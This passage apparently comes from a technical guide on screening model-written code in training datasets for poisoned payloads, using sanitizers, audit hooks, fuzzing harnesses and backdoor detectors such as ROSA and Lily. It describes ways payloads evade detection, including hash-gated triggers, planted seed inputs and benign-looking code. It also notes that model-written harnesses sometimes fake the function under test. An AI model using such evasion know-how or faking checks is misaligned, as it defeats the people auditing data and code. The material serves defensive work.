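- **Memory leaks.** On Linux, AddressSanitizer also reports memory that a program never released. Short example programs often leave this to the operating system. Setting the environment variable `ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0` keeps the filter from rejecting them.
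- **Switches in the code.** A solution can turn the checks off for one of its own functions with the attribute `no_sanitize("address")`, or test whether the sanitizer is present and behave differently. Ordinary answers to programming tasks need neither, so the filter can reject any solution that contains them.

Hooks need more tuning. Python opens many files outside the task's folder when it imports a library, so the hook for files should start after the imports. Hooks on `exec` have the same problem, and `namedtuple`, a standard way to define a small record, uses `eval` internally. A hook on new processes should distinguish a command line passed to a shell from a program started directly with a list of arguments. OpenSSF's *CWE-78* recommends the second form but warns that it does not prevent every attack. Jazzer's `--disabled_hooks` option switches off individual detectors that cause trouble.

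Running the sanitizers on the secure twins from the trial with planted poison is a way to check how well the tuning has worked, because any report on a secure twin is probably a false alarm.

Whether a filter should reject a solution because of a sanitizer report depends on the sanitizer. LLVM says that AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer are not expected to produce false alarms, so a filter can automatically reject solutions they flag. The exception is AddressSanitizer's checks on containers such as C++'s `std::vector`, which can raise false alarms if only part of the program is compiled with them. MemorySanitizer's reports are as reliable only if the team has rebuilt all the libraries with it.

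Whether a hook's report justifies dropping a pair depends on the task. A solution that downloads a web page normally connects to another computer, so a person or a separate model should compare the report with the instruction before the filter drops the pair. If a function that calculates factorials opens a network connection, the team should reject it and investigate its source, because programmers often forget a path check but rarely add a network connection to such a function by accident.

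## Adding fuzzing

AddressSanitizer catches the overflow in `greet` only if the name has 16 or more characters, but the functional test uses "Alice". A fuzzer can supply the missing inputs. It runs a program on thousands of machine-generated inputs and saves any input on which an oracle reports an error.

### How a fuzzer finds the long name

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds. For a training sample, the inputs in the functional tests are a natural choice, so the seed here is "Alice". The fuzzer then repeats a loop:

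1. It picks a saved input and mutates it, for instance by changing a character, deleting a stretch of text or copying one part into another place.
2. It runs the program on the new input, while counters that the compiler has added record which branches run.
3. It saves the input for further mutation if the run reached new code, and otherwise throws it away.
4. If an oracle stops the program, it stores the input and reports it.

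Four copies of "Alice" make 20 characters, which overflow the buffer.

Step 3 makes this different from random testing. Suppose a program checks in four separate conditions whether its input starts with `<`, `x`, `m` and `l`. A random guess at all four bytes succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. The fuzzer saves the first input that starts with `<` and then has to find only the next character. `greet` has no conditions, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer, which has to find the long name by mutation alone.

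### A harness for each function

libFuzzer, the fuzzer that comes with LLVM, passes each input as raw bytes. The harness turns them into arguments and calls the solution:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char out[80];
    char *name = malloc(size + 1);
    if (name == NULL) return 0;
    memcpy(name, data, size);
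    name[size] = '\0';
    greet(name, out, sizeof out);
    free(name);
    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer has its own `main`, so the pipeline must remove the solution's. The line that adds a zero byte is easy to forget. Without it, even a correct `greet` would read past the end of the input, and AddressSanitizer would report an error that is the harness's fault.

Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, works in much the same way. For `read_plain`, the harness decodes the bytes into a file name, calls the function and ignores ordinary errors such as "file not found". The oracle is the hook that reports files opened outside the folder. If a mutation deletes the first seven characters of the seed `reports/may.txt`, the name becomes `/may.txt`, which leads out of the folder, and the hook ends the run. The same input exposes the flaw in `read_guarded`, which checks only for names that start with two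 dots. This method requires someone to write the rule about folders, but not to think of path traversal for this task.

A dataset contains thousands of functions with different parameters, so a language model has to write the harnesses. In large projects, these harnesses often don't compile at first. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 2,259 of 2,960 model-written harnesses for a robotics codebase initially failed to compile, mostly because of missing headers and wrong file paths. Given information about the project, one model got 473 of 740 harnesses to compile and another got only 46. The fuzzing confirmed no weaknesses, but more because of the harnesses than because the code is safe. Harnesses for instruction data should be easier to write, because most solutions are single files that use common libraries.

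A harness that compiles may still not run the solution it is meant to test. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that models sometimes write a dummy version of the function they are supposed to call. Its remedy is to parse each harness and reject any that defines a function with the target's name. Without such a check, the filter would clear a solution it never ran.

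### False crashes

Bad harnesses also produce crashes in good code. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites false-positive rates of up to 94% for earlier generators. In the paper's own system, a model tests its harness with difficult inputs before the real fuzzing starts. These checks caught 58 crashes that the harnesses had caused. The researchers then reported 42 bugs to developers, who confirmed or fixed 29, rejected two and had given no verdict on the other 11. The paper's false-positive rate of 4.8% counts only the two rejections. People make these mistakes too. An audit of 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz found 53 faults.

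*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 102 real bugs in 128 candidate reports, so about 20% of the reports were false. In the same evaluation, fewer than one in 300 reports from an older tool, PromeFuzz, was a real bug. One of PromeFuzz's false reports shows why they are hard to tell from real bugs. The harness chose between two image formats at random but always reserved memory for the smaller one. With the larger format, the image encoder read past the end of that memory, so the error trace pointed deep into the encoder's code even though the mistake was in the harness.

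To avoid such reports, the harness must generate only inputs the function is supposed to accept. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) describes working out the constraints on a function's inputs beforehand and checking afterwards whether the program's other functions could ever cause the crash. A training sample usually has no other functions to check, so a pipeline has to rely on the constraints. If the task asks for the average of a non-empty list, the harness should never pass an empty one.

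The input constraints should come from the instruction, for the same reason as with tests. A model that sees the 16-byte buffer in `greet` might limit names to 15 characters, and the fuzzer would then never find the overflow. An attacker could suggest such a limit in a code comment.

### Fuzzing code that passed unit tests

Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026), in *SAFuzz*, measured how much fuzzing adds to unit tests on model-written programs. They took 96 exercises from CSES, a public collection of algorithm problems, and had a model solve each one with 12 prompts. Six of the prompts steered the model towards a mistake, such as a slow algorithm. They then used the official tests to label each of the 1,152 Java solutions as buggy or clean.

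A model wrote a Jazzer harness for each problem, taking the permitted range of numbers from the problem description and favouring extreme values. The harnesses checked for timeouts, crashes, different outputs for the same input, and signs of integer overflow, such as a negative result from large positive numbers.

The researchers trained a classifier on half of the programs to predict which ones had bugs, and SAFuzz focuses on those. The table covers the other half, 336 buggy and 240 clean programs. The false alarms are calculated from the reported accuracy.

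| Method | Buggy programs found | Clean programs flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated unit tests | 163 (48.6%) | About 40 | 69 minutes |
| Fuzzing, equal time for all | 245 (72.9%) | About 43 | 337 minutes |
| SAFuzz | 226 (67.3%) | About 12 | 141 minutes |
| Unit tests, then SAFuzz | 267 (79.5%) | At least 40 | 148 minutes |

The accuracy reported in the last row would imply only about 11 false alarms. That is too low, because fuzzing does not restore clean programs that the unit tests have already removed.

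The last row is closest to what a filter would do. The unit tests missed 173 buggy programs, and fuzzing found 104 of them, or 60%. But the bugs were slow algorithms, overflows and wrong array indexes, many of them encouraged by the prompt. The study did not include injection, path traversal or deliberate payloads.

SAFuzz raises fewer false alarms mainly because it never fuzzes 198 of the 240 clean programs. Skipping programs that look safe is reasonable for accidental bugs but not for poison, since an attacker can write a payload that looks simple.

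### The cost for a dataset

BigCode's pipeline had about 500,000 responses that passed their tests and kept about 50,000 pairs. With 60 seconds on one processor core for each solution, the two options cost:

500,000 × 60 / 3,600 ≈ 8,300 core-hours

50,000 × 60 / 3,600 ≈ 830 core-hours

On a server with 96 cores, fuzzing takes three and a half days before selection or about nine hours after it, so it makes sense to fuzz after selection. If the fuzzer rejects a sample, the pipeline can fuzz another passing response to the same instruction, so that the task stays in the dataset. Plain fuzzing flagged 18% of clean programs in Yang and colleagues' study. If the fuzzer rejects samples at that rate, the pipeline needs about 61,000 runs, or roughly 1,000 core-hours.

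When all responses to a task crash on the same input, either the harness breaks the rules of the task or all the responses share a flaw. A person should review these cases because the fuzzer cannot distinguish between the two causes.

Less fuzzing time may be enough. Yang and colleagues tried 2 to 90 seconds per program and found few additional bugs once the total passed about 100 minutes, an average of ten seconds for each of the 576 programs. Python code runs more slowly than compiled code, so a team should test this on its own data. Fuzzing only the few tasks that involve security would save far more time, but the solution to any task can contain a payload in a hidden branch.

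Writing the harnesses adds time and expense. Yang and colleagues' model wrote most of its harnesses in less than 20 seconds each. FuzzAgent's model use cost $3.17 per library. At that rate, 50,000 targets would cost about $158,000, but a library is much larger than a typical solution.

### Comparing siblings on generated inputs

Crashes and hangs are faults in nearly any program, but recognizing a wrong answer requires knowing the right one, and nobody knows the right answer for a generated input. If a pipeline has several passing solutions to a task, it can run them all on that input and compare the results.

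*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to choose the best of 64 solutions to a contest problem. For each input, each solution that gave the most common output got a vote. The choice of inputs mattered more than their number. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to better choices than 64 random ones. The researchers then trained a model to read two solutions, run them and look for a valid input on which they differ. Its inputs beat random ones on all three benchmarks in this comparison.

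The file readers show why random inputs do so badly. A generator that produces random letters gets a "file not found" error from every solution, however long it runs. Coverage feedback helps if one harness calls all the sibling solutions, because the first filename that triggers the check in `read_checked` reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it. `read_plain` has no branches, so fuzzing it alone would give the fuzzer no reason to save that filename.

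Even for an input like `../abc`, the results may look the same: `read_checked` rejects the path and `read_plain` finds no such file, so both end in an error. Comparing the types of error would reveal the difference but would also flag many harmless ones. Comparing the files each solution tried to open, as recorded by the hook, works better. Solutions that use random numbers first need a second run on the same input, so that the comparison can ignore results that vary between runs.

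Disagreement exposes an insecure solution if at least one sibling behaves safely and the fuzzer finds an input that makes them behave differently. If all siblings share the flaw, they agree. As the CWEval results showed, this is common even without a poisoned model.

Ma and colleagues' voting rule suits contest problems, where the most common answer is usually right. But like a majority vote on siblings' tests, it could discard the only secure solution. When solutions disagree on an input, a pipeline should examine that input, which is also a good starting point for a security test.

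### Hidden branches

A fuzzer could also find the shipping function's payload, which waits for order number 990017. The chance depends on the harness. At 10,000 runs per second, 60 seconds allow 600,000 inputs. If the harness draws order numbers at random between one and a million, the chance of hitting the right one is about 45%. If it fills a four-byte integer with random bytes, the chance is

600,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.014%

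and the fuzzer would need about 83 hours for an even chance.

Modern fuzzers avoid this search. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that some split a comparison of several bytes into single-byte steps, so that each correct byte counts as progress. Others trace comparisons. If the program compares the fuzzer's 417 with 990017, the fuzzer copies 990017 into the part of the input that held 417.

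Neither technique works if the payload checks a hash of the input, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Copying the expected hash into the input fails because the program would hash that copy too. The backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, similarly ran only if the input carried a signature made with the attacker's private key. Kokkonis and colleagues left it out of their experiments because no fuzzer could trigger it in reasonable time.

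Conditions that depend on the date or the computer's name also get past a fuzzer that varies only the function's arguments. But all these branches can be found because their code never runs. In a short solution, ordinary tests and a minute of fuzzing should reach almost every line, so a team can list the solutions with unreached code and read those parts for anything out of place, such as a hash check in a function that calculates shipping costs.

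A fuzzer can execute a payload without detecting it. For example, a function that sends a customer's address to a stranger does not crash, so the run also needs a hook on network connections or some other way to detect unusual behaviour.

### ROSA and Lily

ROSA is a tool for finding backdoors, hidden functions that a secret input switches on. It relies on the assumption that similar inputs should lead a program to make similar system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. Suppose someone has changed `sudo`, the Unix command for running programs as another user, so that it accepts the password "let_me_in". Wrong passwords normally lead to an error message, but "let_me_in" starts a program, so its system calls differ.

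ROSA first fuzzes the program for one minute to collect examples of normal behaviour. In a much longer second phase, it matches each new input with the example that ran the most similar code, and reports a possible backdoor if the two used different types of system calls.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested their fuzzing-based backdoor detector on 17 backdoors, seven of them real. It found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven reports per backdoor. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer had never triggered the backdoor. The detector missed one backdoor, in a router's web server, in all ten runs with standard seeds, but found it in seven of ten runs when the seeds were simple web requests.

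Lily, a newer tool from three of the same researchers, is meant to check updates to open-source software. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) fuzz the new version for ten minutes and record the set of system call types that each input causes. Lily raises an alarm only if an input causes a set that the new version did not produce on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

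| | Single changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| Runs with a false alarm on harmless updates | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Detection after the attacker planted 100 inputs | 54% | 46% |

In tests on 13 programs, Lily caught every backdoor in at least one of 20 runs. Individual runs missed backdoors most often in old releases with poor harnesses. When only one of the two conditions was required, false alarms rose to between 10% and 58%.

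In the most successful evasion, shown in the last row of the table, an attacker first adds the secret condition without the payload, so that the fuzzer saves inputs that meet it. When the payload arrives later, its behaviour on those inputs counts as normal. A stricter mode that removes suspicious saved inputs restored the detection rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for single changes and 18% for releases. The researchers also say they cannot rule out some attacks, including cryptographic checks and payloads that use only the program's usual combinations of system calls.

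A training sample has no earlier version, but it could be compared with its siblings. The filter would raise an alarm if a solution made a type of request that none of its siblings makes on the same input. This would catch the shipping payload once the fuzzer triggers it, and the factorial function that steals data on every call. Lily's rule would miss the factorial function, because a payload that always runs is part of the program's normal behaviour. In Python, audit hook events would be easier to compare than system calls, because the interpreter makes many system calls of its own.

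The comparison would not catch `read_plain`, because opening `secret.txt` and opening `notes.txt` use the same types of system calls. Detecting a missing check requires a rule based on the path itself.

The planted-input attack also works against fuzzing. If the seeds come from tests that an attacker wrote, they can include the secret value and make the payload look normal, so the seeds should come from the team's own tests.

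At their published running times, Lily and ROSA would need too much compute to screen a whole dataset. For 50,000 samples, Lily's ten minutes on four cores per sample would take about 33,000 core-hours, and ROSA's average of an hour and a half on eight cores would take about 600,000. Both tools were tested on programs far larger than a typical solution, so a minute per sample may be enough, but nobody seems to have tested either on short functions.

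### What fuzzing adds, by type of payload

No published study seems to have fuzzed poisoned instruction pairs, so the conclusions below are inferences that an experiment on deliberately poisoned data would have to confirm.

| Payload | Does fuzzing add protection? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error on unusual input, as in `greet` | Yes | A build with sanitizers |
| Hang or runaway recursion on unusual input | Yes | A time limit and the task's limits on input size |
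| Missing check, as in `read_plain` | Often | A hook with a suitable rule, or a sibling that has the check |
| Branch behind a direct comparison, such as order number 990017 | Yes | Comparison tracing, and a hook or sibling to reveal the effect |
| Branch behind a hash or signature | No | A person who reads the unreached code |
| Payload that runs on every call, such as the factorial function | No | A hook during the ordinary tests |
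| Disabled certificate check or weak hash function | No | A specific rule or a security test |
| Missing authorisation | Rarely | A sibling with the check, and a harness that tries several users |
| Payload in a comment or docstring | No | Removing or reading the text |
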